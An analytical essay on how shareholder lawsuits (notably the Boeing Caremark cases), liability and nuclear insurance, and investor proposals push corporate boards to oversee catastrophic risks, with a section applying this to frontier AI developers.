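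A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chair, first wrote to the directors a week later, telling them the fleet was safe. Regulators at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a correction, the plane's software would cause a fatal crash every two or three years. Boeing's own analysis supported this estimate, but managers did not tell the board.

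The directors first met about the crash 25 days after it, on a call that Muilenburg had described as optional. Nobody took minutes. At a two-day meeting in December, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished. On 10 March a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

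In September 2021 Zurn let the shareholders' claim against the directors go ahead on both grounds, finding that the board had set up no system for overseeing aircraft safety and had then ignored the first crash, which it could not help knowing about. Shareholders usually have to prove bad faith by inference, but here Zurn found evidence of it in the directors' own words. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that every board meeting began with product safety at Medtronic, a medical device company where he and another Boeing director, David Calhoun, had served. Zurn took this as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Calhoun had also falsely told newspapers that the board met "very, very quickly" after the first crash.

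Collins's email is probably the best example in the case of a director paying attention, and it helped the people suing him. A board that leaves no record of its concerns has nothing to show a judge, but a cautious lawyer might still conclude from the email that directors should raise such concerns by telephone.

### What the lawsuit added

Boeing and the shareholders settled in November 2021, and the court approved the settlement the following March. The company received $237.5 million. It promised to have an Aerospace Safety Committee on its board, give the board regular safety reports, separate the roles of chair and chief executive, and have at least three directors who knew about aviation, engineering or product safety. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) places the settlement among the largest ever in a suit of this type.

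But the 2021 opinion shows that the board had already set up the committee on 26 August 2019, five and a half months after the second crash and 12 weeks before the first of the suits that led to the settlement. Muilenburg also lost the chair in October 2019, shortly before that suit. The crashes, the grounding of the fleet and the investigations therefore seem to have prompted these reforms. The directors may well have expected shareholders to sue, and that could have made them act sooner, but the dates don't show whether it did, because so much else was happening to Boeing at the time.

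The settlement required the company to keep arrangements that a later board could have abandoned, and it added new commitments. This may matter more than prompting the first reforms, because organisations tend to become less vigilant some years after a disaster. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Judging by the order of the court exhibits, about 15 of these meetings took place in the two years before the next accident, when no comparable event was forcing directors to consider the subject.

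The settlement money was a much weaker incentive. By 2020 Boeing estimated that the crashes had cost it more than $22.5 billion, about 95 times the later settlement. A director who could ignore the risk of losing that much of the company's money would hardly worry about another 1%. Insurers also often pay to settle claims like these, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). Directors may be more afraid of a judge describing their conduct in public.

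### The door plug

By 2022 safety came up at every Boeing board meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee received a register of risks and reports on recent incidents. Managers were supposed to tell the committee or the board about a serious event within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets, and workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts to replace the rivets. Nobody working that day had experience of opening and closing door plugs. The workers did not put the bolts back, record their removal, or carry out a quality inspection.

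| | The crashes of 2018 and 2019 | The blowout of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None until April 2019 | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Safety at full board meetings | Not a regular topic | At every meeting |
| Reports on aircraft safety | When managers chose to send them | Regular, in several set forms |
| First meeting after the accident | Optional call, 25 days after the first crash | Committee met within a day |
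| Shareholders' claim against directors | Survived, then settled | Dismissed |

The directors reacted much faster this time. Some of the committee's members planned to join a factory inspection, which took place within two weeks. But the FAA soon alleged 97 cases in which Boeing or Spirit had not complied with FAA requirements, and the accident investigators concluded that the missing bolts were part of a systemic problem.

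Shareholders sued again, arguing that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. They filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from the regular reports the reformed board had been receiving. On 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case, giving a different reason for each kind of warning.

Many warnings described ordinary business risks. The board knew, for example, that its workforce was new and inexperienced after the pandemic, that suppliers were sending defective parts, and that workers sometimes did jobs out of sequence. Reports about such risks may show only that the reporting system works.

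Other warnings lacked detail. The directors had learned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew what the notices were about. Some FAA actions concerned the company's policy on recording the removal of parts, the step that went wrong with the bolts.

The closest call was probably "stamping", the practice of certifying a manufacturing step as complete. Directors had seen several reports that employees were stamping incorrectly. In 2023 managers told them that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But managers had also described an analysis of the causes, extra training and better tracking. Zurn concluded that the directors had seen a problem management was working on, not a red flag that required the board to step in.

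The last group had too little to do with the accident. A red flag has to point to misconduct similar to what later harmed the company. Debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools could both be dangerous, but the shareholders had not argued that either had loosened the door plug.

The shareholders also objected to production targets that they said Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn treated these as business decisions, and noted that managers had postponed the target of 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. She contrasted the case with one in which shareholders of Massey Energy, owner of the Upper Big Branch mine, alleged that a dominant chief executive knowingly broke mining safety laws to save money. The legal protection for business decisions does not cover directors who choose to profit from breaking the law.

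### Attention or paperwork?

The two opinions are consistent. Directors can protect themselves by sincerely trying to set up a system, receiving its reports, and keeping a record of both. Whether the planes were safer afterwards makes little difference to their liability. A lawyer can fit most of what a board needs to do on one page. Yim and colleagues advise boards to identify the key risks, assign each to a committee, consider a regular schedule for reports, and record their oversight, for example in minutes. In a separate note, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, Larkin, Bookout and Bannon suggest that directors review their monitoring and reporting.

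If Ocasio is right that agendas and committees steer attention, even a board that does all this to please its lawyers will attend more to the danger. Zurn refused to count the reports against the directors, quoting Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Her refusal also helps to keep reports coming, because managers would have a reason to send fewer if every warning in the board papers could later become evidence of disloyalty.

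Other parts of the Boeing story look more like paperwork. In the spring of 2019 the board set up a temporary committee on aircraft policies, which held 18 sessions with experts. More than half of those sessions had only one director present. By 2023, directors had been receiving reports on stamping for two years, and the problem had not changed. Zurn mostly describes what managers reported to the reformed board and what managers were doing about each problem. She records little of what directors asked, since she did not need it to decide the case.

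The ruling may also discourage directors from asking some questions. Suppose a Boeing director had asked what the FAA's notices were about and learned that workers were failing to record the removal of parts. The answer could have prevented the accident. But if the board had then done nothing useful with it, the answer would also have been the best red flag for shareholders to cite in court. A director who does not ask is safer in court, as long as a reporting system exists. I doubt that many directors avoid questions for this reason, but their lawyers may consider it.

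Lawsuits therefore seem most useful against boards that have no arrangements for overseeing a major danger. Such a board has an obvious weakness that is cheap to fix. Once it has a committee, a schedule and reports, improving them brings little further legal benefit.

It is much harder to say whether the reforms reduced harm. The 2024 blowout was far less deadly than the crashes, but one accident can't show that the board made the difference. The committee may still have been useful, since its questions may have helped catch defects that nobody has counted.

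Companies can also be sued over what they tell investors about oversight. A court in Virginia refused to dismiss federal claims by Boeing's shareholders that the company had misled them about safety. Yim and colleagues report that an appeals court later reversed an order allowing one of the suits to proceed as a class action, because the plaintiffs had no sound way to calculate damages. A glowing description of a board's safety work may expose it to more legal risk than mediocre safety work does. That gives companies another reason to write the vague reports that investors ignore.

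### Claims that survive

Directors without a reporting system still have reason to worry about lawsuits. On 2 September 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against former directors of Teligent, a bankrupt drug company. The complaint alleged that for a long period the company had no board committee responsible for complying with Food and Drug Administration rules, and no procedure requiring managers to report regulatory problems to the board (Bonadurer, 2026, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*). The directors could not rely on occasional reports from managers, because a system that lets managers decide whether to report a problem falls short of the legal minimum.

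The court dismissed the red-flags part of the claim. Directors had heard of the regulator's warning letters, but the complaint suggested that nobody had fully explained their significance. Evidence that directors heard nothing weakens a claim that they knowingly ignored a warning. But a board can also be liable if its directors heard nothing because it had no system for informing them.

After Teligent failed, the administrator of its bankruptcy plan brought the claim for the company itself, and so did not have to show that the board was unable to decide impartially. The judge asked only whether the allegations could conceivably support a claim, a much lower standard than Boeing's shareholders faced. A disaster that ruins a company therefore makes it easier to sue the directors. An administrator recovers money mainly for the company's creditors, who may include the victims.

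Claims about red flags can proceed if directors delay ending an illegal practice. In a 2025 case described by Yim and colleagues, Regions Bank's directors took a year and a half to end an unlawful practice while they looked for replacement revenue. The judge inferred that they may have acted in bad faith, and accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if no single one did. In early 2026 the same judge let a claim proceed over how the leaders of eXp World Holdings had responded to warnings of sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). Yim and colleagues see the 2026 Boeing ruling as a return to a narrower approach, though they acknowledge its facts were unusually favourable to the directors.

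### Dangers that break no law

Boeing's case depended partly on whether a warning was about breaking the law or running a business. Zurn wrote, quoting an earlier case, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors have wide discretion over how much risk the business should take, but none to break the law.

This distinction leaves directors largely free of oversight liability for cyber attacks. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds after hackers compromised its software, in the attack that also led to the SEC's failed case. In a 2022 ruling that Zurn quotes, the judge held that, where no law sets a standard, how much effort to spend on stopping other people's crimes is a business judgement. He knew of no Delaware case that had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in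 which they would be. In 2021 another judge dismissed a claim against the directors of Marriott, whose shareholders had argued that updates on weaknesses in its Starwood chain's cyber security were red flags.

This gap may remain even when a risk is mission-critical. Food safety at Blue Bell and aircraft safety at Boeing were central to the business, but regulators also supervised both. Cyber security can be just as central to a software company without carrying comparable legal duties. Yim and colleagues describe the board's duty as covering legal compliance and "other key risks". Practising lawyers may therefore advise directors to oversee both in the same way, but a judge is likely to treat them differently.

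A specific rule can make ignoring a danger a breach of the law as well as a questionable choice. If the directors of a New York bank knowingly skipped the review of cyber security reports that the state now requires, shareholders could point to a broken law. Lawsuits of this kind are therefore more likely to strengthen a rule than to replace one. The electricity company's directors would have much more to fear from ignoring a missed legal deadline for inspecting lines than from ignoring advice to inspect them more often.

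### How the doctrine might apply to AI

As of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. No such ruling seems to have followed by early December, so predictions of how a court would rule have to be inferred from cases about ice cream, aircraft and drugs.

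The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the standard will stay the same and only the evidence will change. He is mainly concerned with companies that use AI to detect fraud or screen complaints, so that software influences which warnings reach the board. He thinks directors would have to make a sincere effort to have a model tested and supervised, but would not need to understand how it works. They should also treat signs that the monitoring is failing as warnings. If an automated system raises fewer alerts while whistleblowers and regulators raise more complaints, the system may no longer be detecting problems.

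A frontier AI company may rely on automated monitors too, but its greatest danger is its own product. Safety is arguably as mission-critical there as food safety was at Blue Bell, so a board would be taking a legal risk if it had no committee on catastrophic risk, no schedule for discussing it and no required reports about it. This part of the doctrine is the most likely to influence AI boards before any disaster, because lawyers can compare a company's arrangements with the failings in Marchand and tell directors what is missing.

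A board that has these arrangements would be much harder to sue. But if a law requires the company to follow its own safety framework, and directors knowingly let it break that framework, the claim would resemble the ones that survive dismissal. If no law covers the danger, a judge could treat the amount the company spends on reducing it as a business decision, as with SolarWinds. A fast schedule for releasing new models could get the same protection as Boeing's production targets, even if the board had heard general warnings about haste.

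The requirement that a red flag resemble the later harm is especially hard to meet for a new technology. Boeing's first crash was a clear warning of the second because the same software caused both. The first AI catastrophe might resemble no earlier incident, and under the 2026 ruling a general warning that powerful models could be dangerous would probably not count as a red flag. A claim would be much stronger if a test report had shown that a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had then decided to release it without safeguards, and someone had used it that way. Testing for specific dangers therefore gives directors better information but also creates better evidence against them.

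Even a successful claim would compensate the company, not the people it harmed, so the incentive problem that limited liability creates would remain. Bad faith is also easiest to prove after an accident, which may be too late for a frontier AI company.

Companies can also leave Delaware if they dislike its rulings. In Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, Frank Favia, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, said a decision friendly to companies could give Delaware's court an edge over courts in Nevada and Texas, and one friendly to shareholders could have the opposite effect.

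## Can insurers make boards attend?

Shareholders' lawsuits take years, and insurers often pay the settlements. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one, and it deals with the company every year, when the policy comes up for renewal. It could press directors about a danger before anything goes wrong.

### What an insurer can do

Suppose the electricity company wants $1 billion of cover against fire claims. If the insurer's engineers think there is a 1% chance of a full loss each year, the insurer expects to pay out $10 million a year on average and will charge somewhat more than that. If the engineers find that line inspections are two years behind and put the chance at 2%, the price will roughly double. The increase then appears in this year's budget, and someone has to explain it, even though there has never been a fire.

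The insurer can also set conditions, such as covering the company only if it clears the backlog by spring. It can send its own engineers to inspect the lines, or refuse to insure the company at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes other tools, such as funding safety research and making the company bear the first part of any loss. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

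But insurance also weakens the company's motive to take care, because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. Trout, who works at a company that specialises in insuring AI, expects insurers to achieve this most often with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers do little to punish carelessness about such risks and people tend to underestimate them.

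Liability insurers, who pay when someone sues the policyholder, can also save money without preventing accidents. For example, destroying records of negligence makes a company less likely to lose in court but doesn't make a disaster less likely. Trout warns that insurers will prefer legal manoeuvring wherever it costs less than reducing harm.

### Cover for directors

Almost all public companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for lawyers and settlements when someone sues their directors or executives. Insurers lose money when boards fail, so we might expect them to watch boards closely.

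*The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) found that directors' and officers' liability insurers neither monitored governance while a policy was in force nor controlled the cost of defending claims. The study drew on interviews with brokers, underwriters (who decide whom to insure and at what price) and others in the business. The insurers didn't require or provide services to prevent losses, as Insurance Journal (2007) summarised the findings, and they let companies choose their own lawyers. Property insurers, by contrast, commonly make cover conditional on precautions.

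Baker and Griffith blamed this partly on who buys the insurance. Managers choose the policy, and they buy it to protect themselves as well as the company. An insurer that asked to sit in on audit committee meetings might benefit shareholders, but the managers could buy from a competitor that asked for less.

Another explanation, from Verstein's *Changing Guards* (2022), is that insurers expect to keep their customers for years. Suppose an insurer pays $30 million after a scandal and then raises the company's premium by $6 million a year. After five years it has recovered its money, so the payout was in effect a loan. Verstein argues that insurers who can recoup losses this way will tolerate even the worst governance. He proposes making companies change insurers periodically, so that no insurer can count on future premiums to make up for a claim.

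The price of cover could still affect directors. In a companion article, Baker and Griffith (2007) examined how underwriters take governance into account when they set prices. But according to *Failed Governance* (2018), a review of their later book, they found that premiums do not really rise and fall with risk. Even if premiums did, the company pays them, and an extra million dollars a year may not be worth a director's time at a company with billions in revenue.

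Baker and Griffith concluded that, because insurers do so little to control moral hazard, this kind of insurance also makes shareholder suits less effective at aligning managers' interests with those of shareholders. A director who fears a Caremark claim still has a reputation to protect but usually expects someone else to pay. Their interviews are nearly twenty years old and concerned governance in general rather than catastrophes, but Verstein found in 2022 that all the available evidence still supported the same conclusion.

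### Ransomware

Cyber insurers also asked little of their customers at first. In a young and competitive market, most neither required good security nor gave discounts for it. Then criminals began using ransomware heavily, locking victims' files until they paid. The 20 largest US groups of cyber insurers paid out 44.6% of their premiums in claims in 2019 and 66.9% in 2020, according to National Association of Insurance Commissioners figures quoted in Smith (2022). Insurers also have to pay staff and brokers, so the higher claims left much less room for profit.

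Insurers responded to the rise in ransomware claims by raising prices, halving the cover they offered some customers, and starting to check customers' security. Buyers would have to undergo detailed audits and prove that they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, according to Information Age's *Ransomware threatens cyberinsurers*. JD Supra's *Increased Ransomware Claims Have Led to Increased Underwriting Scrutiny* describes extra application forms and six security controls that underwriters looked for. It was not uncommon for underwriters to deem an organisation with poor security uninsurable.

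Insurers used price, conditions, inspection and refusal together only after they had lost money. They neglected the danger while claims were low, much as boards do. But the pressure they apply has lasted longer than the alarm that usually follows an accident. In 2026 an adviser at the risk-modelling firm CyberCube told CIO Dive that organisations with weak security may still face more scrutiny and restricted cover.

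It is harder to tell whether customers became safer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 companies use multi-factor authentication, and 2% of those 600 suffer a ransomware attack each year, compared with 6% of the other 400. If insurers accept only the first group, insured companies will suffer attacks a third as often as uninsured ones, even if no company changed anything. To show that insurers improved security, a researcher would have to follow the same companies before and after they bought cover.

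One such comparison found no significant difference in ransomware attacks between companies that bought cyber insurance and similar companies that did not. This eases the worry that criminals seek out insured companies because they can afford a ransom. But it gives no sign that buying insurance made companies safer, though the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit.

The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank for insurers, calls cyber insurance a potentially powerful but "still under-realised" way to govern security. In a summary of the same work, it says the evidence suggests that insurers influence their customers' security. It also cites a study in which 92% of the potential losses that customers reported fell within their cover, but that shows only that the policies cover most of what customers claim for.

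The law professor Shauhin Talesh is more sceptical. After interviewing and observing people in the industry and analysing its documents, he concluded that insurers' risk-management services are largely symbolic, making customers look responsible but falling short of improving data security. Trout cites more worrying research, which found that cyber insurers sent in lawyers who buried damning information after a breach. This could lower the insurer's costs while leaving the directors and other companies with less to learn from.

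Even where insurers improve security, directors may not be involved. A security manager can fill in the application form and turn on multi-factor authentication without telling the board, which may hear about it only if the insurer refuses cover or the price jumps. That may be good enough for a precaution that fits on a checklist, but directors would need to be involved in one that delayed a product or closed a plant.

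### The nuclear operators

American nuclear power is the strongest example of insurers getting boards to attend to catastrophic risk, although insurers were only part of the system. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every organisation licensed to run a US commercial reactor has belonged to it since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how it worked.

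About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including experienced staff from other utilities, visits each nuclear plant. The team examines areas such as operations, maintenance, training and safety culture, and watches the control-room crew handle exercises on a simulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The team tells the utility's chief executive the rating privately at a final meeting.

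The chief executives must also attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answer to their peers, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors, but "less so" at two of its coal-fired units. Such direct comparisons of the attention a leader gives to two kinds of plant are rare.

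If a utility does not respond, INPO's procedure allows it to go to the board of directors and finally to suspend the utility's membership. By 2007 it had never had to do so. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to get insurance because of an arrangement with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the utilities jointly own. Members instruct INPO to show NEIL their evaluation reports, and NEIL checks them for anything that could affect whether it can insure the plant.

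NEIL can also make each utility pay for the others' failures. After large losses it can charge every member up to ten times its annual premium, and it requires members to have a good credit rating or provide collateral so that they could pay, according to the rating agency AM Best. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project set a premium of $4,785,000 and a possible extra charge of $47,850,000. A utility could owe that sum without having made a mistake, so it has good reason to care how its competitors run their reactors. An earlier AM Best assessment noted that NEIL had never used this power and that it employed nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses.

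#### What happened at Peach Bottom

The system did not always work quickly. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. A year later it gave the plant its worst rating, and in late 1986 its second worst. On 31 March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

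In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out this history in a letter to a committee of the company's directors. He wrote that managers had had more than ample warning and that the corporate culture "down played, rejected, or ignored problems". He asked that every director receive a copy. John Austin (1988), a senior executive, forwarded the letter to the regulator and accepted that the company's leaders were responsible, though he thought the letter raised no new substantive issues.

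The first contact with the board in Pate's chronology is a briefing in August 1987, at the committee's request, nearly three years after the first warning and five months after the shutdown. NEIL, the insurer, had been entitled to the reports since 1984 because it had demanded them as a condition of insurance, but Pate mentions no action by NEIL before the regulator closed the plant. INPO had told the chief executive exactly what was wrong, but he had not acted effectively.

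Events moved faster after the letter. The company's president resigned in February 1988, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March the company announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and said its chief executive would retire in April. The letter was probably one of several causes, since the plant had been shut for most of a year and the regulator had rejected the company's explanation.

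#### Why it worked there

The industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier rates. These figures come from INPO itself, and they don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO rather than the regulator, better equipment or the profits from running a plant without interruption. Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

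The system also missed serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which operators found in 2002. INPO called this a defining moment for the industry, and every US station then carried out INPO's recommendations. That was an unusually thorough response to a near miss at another company, and it came 23 years after Three Mile Island.

This was possible partly because INPO had only 27 members in 2007, few enough for the chief executives to know one another and for an inspection team to visit every plant. The members also knew that they "sink or swim together," as Morris put it, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

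They also had a strong regulator behind them. INPO could embarrass Philadelphia Electric's managers, but the government could close the plant. The company needed permission to restart, so its managers could not just wait for the criticism to pass.

NEIL's interests also happen to match the public's quite well. It insures the plants and the income they earn, not harm to neighbours. But a meltdown would destroy the reactor whether or not radiation escaped, so NEIL's efforts to protect the plant also protect people nearby. Operators' liability to neighbours is a weaker incentive, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps it at the maximum insurance available to the industry (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

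### Insurance for AI

Many companies already have insurance against harm from AI, though they and their insurers may not have planned it. Older cyber and liability policies often don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Courts also tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The insurer has not charged for the risk or asked about it, so silent cover gives a board no reason to discuss AI.

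Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, prepared exclusions for generative AI in 2025, and other insurers wrote their own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) reported that exclusions were growing, while policies that expressly covered AI were new and inconsistent. Cyber insurers have also begun to ask about AI when customers renew, according to the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson. An exclusion could get directors' attention, since a company that finds it has lost its cover must decide whether to bear the risk or use less AI.

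Trout and colleagues, some of whom come from insurers and AI companies, think policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. The lead author's employer would gain from a larger market. Underwriters would test an AI system before insuring it, without waiting for years of claims, much as cyber insurers can hire friendly hackers to attack a customer's network. But many underwriters may not yet be looking closely at AI risks. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed these risks adequately, while in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way to govern AI agents.

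#### What frontier developers can buy

Frontier AI companies can buy the same kinds of liability insurance as other technology firms. One kind covers mistakes in their products and services, another covers injuries and property damage, and some cyber policies might pay if their software made a breach worse. Trout wrote in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the harms seen so far, such as false information or copyright violations.

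The policies would probably cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. Trout is almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer will pay for any one claim. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers across all its policies, which would pay for 2% of the damage in the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster. US property and liability insurers had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital in total, so paying for one such disaster would use up nearly all of it.

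The threat of refusing cover also affects some developers more than others. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay a $20 billion claim out of its own resources, and may care little whether an insurer will cover it. A smaller developer has more to lose, because business customers practically insist that their suppliers carry general liability and cyber cover. But those customers mostly worry about ordinary claims. An insurer could be satisfied with how a developer handles these and exclude catastrophes from the policy without ever raising them with the board.

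#### Losses that resist insurance

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are no past claims for an AI catastrophe. Even records of smaller incidents go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, and report that the worst incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Insurers have managed without long records before by modeling how hurricanes, terrorist attacks or epidemics cause damage. But experts disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen and how likely it is.

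Insurance also depends on customers not all suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who use AI, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss each year. The insurer's average annual cost is $100 million whether their systems fail independently or one flaw in a shared model affects them all. But with independent failures it would cover about ten losses in a typical year, while a shared flaw would create a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

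| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in most years | $70 million to $130 million | None |
| Claims in a one-in-100 year | About $180 million | $10 billion |

If failures were independent, an insurer could charge $150 million a year and rarely lose money, but with the shared flaw it would need $10 billion in reserve for the same premiums. The real market is closer to the shared-flaw case than insurers would like, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at a model provider. The exclusion would protect insurers but remove their reason to check whether the provider was safe.

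Insurers may also withdraw just when companies need them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in a similar way and made it worse.

Both papers suggest that the main AI developers jointly own an insurer, similar to NEIL, to cover the catastrophes that commercial insurers exclude. Trout argues that an insurer with a few very large customers would have the money and the motive to examine each of them closely, unlike one with thousands of small policies. He thinks the developers are unlikely to set it up unprompted, because they are racing for market share and tend to be overconfident, so governments would have to require the cover. He would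 also ban "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure only itself, because a developer could use one to meet the requirement without any outsider examining its work.

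## Can investors make boards attend?

Shareholders lose money if a disaster ruins the company, whereas an insurer can exclude catastrophes from its policy. Shareholders also elect the directors, so they can ask about a danger every year and vote against directors who give a poor answer.

### What investors can do

Suppose a pension fund thinks the electricity company is neglecting its power lines. The fund can ask to speak privately with the chair. If that doesn't help, it can put a proposal to the annual meeting, such as one requesting a yearly report on overdue inspections. It can vote against the directors on the safety committee, or nominate a retired fire engineer for the board and campaign for other shareholders to elect her. It can also sell its shares, but the buyer may care less about fires, and the fund would no longer have a vote.

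Most shareholders vote before a shareholder meeting on a form the company sends out, called a proxy. Since the 1940s an SEC rule, Rule 14a-8, has let small shareholders put proposals on that form at the company's expense. Someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can qualify. The proposals are usually advisory, so directors may legally ignore even one that wins a majority. Large investors buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis.

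A shareholder proposal can get directors' attention even if it loses. The company normally prints the board's reasons for opposing it, so somebody has to write down what the board does about the danger. That person may be a lawyer rather than a director, as with the annual cyber security sections. Private talks with investors might influence directors more, but they leave no public record, so most of the evidence comes from proposals and votes.

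### Owners of the whole market

An index fund owns a slice of nearly every large listed company. If an electricity company burns down a town, the fund may also own part of the hotel chain, the insurer and the bank that lose money as a result. Such investors, often called universal owners, have a financial reason to care about harm that one company does to others.

The earlier example shows how much this could matter. A $50 billion company has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance. Suppose $600 billion of the damage would fall on listed companies, including the one responsible.

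| | Investor with 5% of this company only | Fund with 5% of every listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $2.5 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected saving from the precaution | $12.5 million | $150 million |
| Share of the cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result | loss of $87.5 million | gain of $50 million |

The fund, unlike the other investor, should want the precaution. But the fund counts only losses to its shares. However many people the precaution saved, the fund would also lose money on it if less than $400 billion of the damage fell on listed companies.

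The fund's manager also has a much weaker incentive than the fund. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $25,000 a year if the fund gained $50 million, not enough to pay an engineer to study the company. Rival funds that held the same shares would gain as much without doing any work. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst have argued that index fund managers therefore spend too little on overseeing companies.

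### Climate proposals

Investors have filed hundreds of proposals about climate change, which makes it the best test of whether investor pressure works. *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2021) covers 265 S&P 500 companies from 2010 to 2016, all of which had received proposals on social or environmental subjects. The data contain 1,110 observations, each for one company in one year. In a third of them, the company faced at least one environmental proposal.

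Flammer and her colleagues measured disclosure with a yearly questionnaire from the non-profit CDP, which covers regulatory risks, physical risks such as floods, and other risks such as damage to a company's reputation. Companies disclosed an average of 2.2 of these three types. The researchers followed each company over time and adjusted for trends that affected all of them. Each additional environmental proposal was associated with a company disclosing 0.10 more types of risk the next year, an increase of about 4.6%.

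A company that was becoming more open might attract more proposals and also disclose more, without one causing the other. To deal with this, the researchers used "waves", in which one shareholder sends the same proposal to at least five companies in a season. A wave should depend more on the shareholder's plans than on changes at any one company. Using waves as an instrument raised the estimate to 0.35 types, or about 16%. Waves could still coincide with other pressures, since investors might send a climate wave to oil companies just when regulators are pressing them too. In the simpler analysis, though, the result held when the researchers allowed for separate trends in each industry.

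Proposals from long-term institutional investors had an estimated effect of 0.15 types, while the estimate for short-term institutions was close to zero. The differences between groups of investors were not statistically significant, though it would make sense for managers to listen more to owners who intend to stay.

Share prices also rose when companies disclosed climate risks after a shareholder proposal. Across 248 cases, they rose about 0.9% to 1.2% more over 21 trading days than the wider market would predict. Investors hardly responded to the compulsory cyber sections. They may learn more about a company from a voluntary disclosure than from a compulsory one.

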